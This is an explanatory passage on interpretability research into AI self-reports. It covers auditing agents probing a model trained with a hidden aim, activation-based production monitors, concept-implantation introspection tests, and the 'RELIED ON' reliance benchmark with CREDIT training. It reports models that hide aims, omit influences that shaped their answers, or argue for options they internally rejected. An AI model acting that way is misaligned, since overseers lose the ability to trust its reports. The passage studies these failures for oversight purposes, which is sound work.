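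In a final check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an auditing agent to investigate a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden aim. Agents with an autoencoder found the root cause more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without seeing the data that had produced the aim. This shows that the descriptions contain useful leads, even if many of their claims are false.

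According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026), Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for them is growing because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

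### Asking the model

Anyone can ask a model what it was thinking about, even without access to its activations, but the evidence is mixed on whether the answer describes anything inside the model.

Gurnee and colleagues told a model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and began its reply for it with a claim to have detected one. When they added the lens vector for "lightning" at the user's message, the model named lightning. Across many concepts, it named the right one in 54% of trials. This rate fell to 9% when the researchers switched off the 1% of attention heads that best transmit lens content, but did not fall when they switched off random heads. The answers therefore depended on the model's internal state.

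However, the researchers wrote the claim of detection themselves, so the experiment tests whether a model can name an implanted concept, not whether it notices one. When nothing was implanted, the model still answered "elephant", a word that was already near the top of the lens readout for the user's message. Someone who read only the answer would have wrongly concluded that a concept had been implanted.

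Dehaene and Naccache point to less favourable earlier results, in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had done so. Models may also fail to mention a conflict that the lens reveals. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then started new replies with the option it had rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens immediately afterwards, yet the model still argued for the rejected option in 88% of cases.

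Asking a model about its internal state can also change that state. The label "adjective" appeared in the lens output only when the model had to report the part of speech. The model may therefore honestly describe a state that the question created, rather than the one it was in when it acted.

### Scoring statements of what the model relied on

A model's statement about what it relied on is easier to check, because an investigator can measure reliance from outside. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, gave models trivia questions with a suggested answer and told them to end with a line beginning "RELIED ON" that named any information their answer depended on. Then they removed the suggestion and asked each question four more times.

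A suggestion counts as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it present and at most once in four tries without it. It counts as non-influential if the model didn't adopt the answer, or gave it at least three times without the suggestion. They left out the cases in between. Their measure is balanced accuracy:

$$BA = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[P(\text{credits it} \mid \text{influential}) + P(\text{does not} \mid \text{non-influential})\bigr]$$

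A model that always or never credits the suggestion scores 0.5. GPT-5.5 credited 55% of influential suggestions and 23% of non-influential ones, so it scores (0.55 + 0.77) / 2 = 0.66. That was the highest score among eleven leading models, and the lowest was 0.50. Nine of the models credited only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of them, but also 65% of the non-influential ones.

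#### Training models to report reliance

Zhou and colleagues then trained each of four open-weight models on its own answers. They kept the reasoning and the answer unchanged but rewrote the last line to match the measured influence. The method, called CREDIT, raised balanced accuracy to between 0.85 and 0.90 on new questions.

These scores need a comparison with a very simple rule, which says that the model relied on the suggestion whenever its answer matches it. The rule scores 0.76 to 0.89, mostly because a model seldom gives a wrong suggested answer by itself. A statement is more useful when the answer agrees with the suggestion and the user can't tell whether the model would have said the same anyway. On those answers the rule can only score 0.5. The table gives the scores before and after training for the three models with both figures:

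| Model | All answers | Answers that agree with the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.86 | 0.49 → 0.77 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.68 → 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 → 0.87 | 0.64 → 0.74 |

The last column is the better guide to what the models learned, and the gains there are still large. They depended on correct labels, since a version of Qwen3-8B trained on shuffled labels stayed at 0.50. Another version had learned to acknowledge influence in its reasoning, which scored 0.74, but its final statements stayed at 0.50. After CREDIT training, the final line contradicted a draft in the reasoning in 26% of the responses that had such a draft.

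Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. A model could learn to say that a suggestion influenced its answer when the question is obscure but not when it is easy, and it would often be right without any access to its own activations. The measure also misses information that only strengthened an answer the model would have given anyway.

Training a model to report its reliance on one source of information doesn't automatically improve its reports about others. When Qwen3-8B was trained only on user suggestions, its score for reporting reliance on tool results fell from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to credit either the user or nothing. Training on suggestions, retrieved passages, tool results and other AIs' answers together raised that score to 0.84. It also helped with some sources that weren't in the training data, but hardly at all with notes in the system prompt,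 where a developer puts standing instructions. If the warning about deleting folders was in the assistant's system prompt, a "RELIED ON" line would be a poor guide to whether the warning mattered, and the owner would still have to remove it and run the assistant again to find out.
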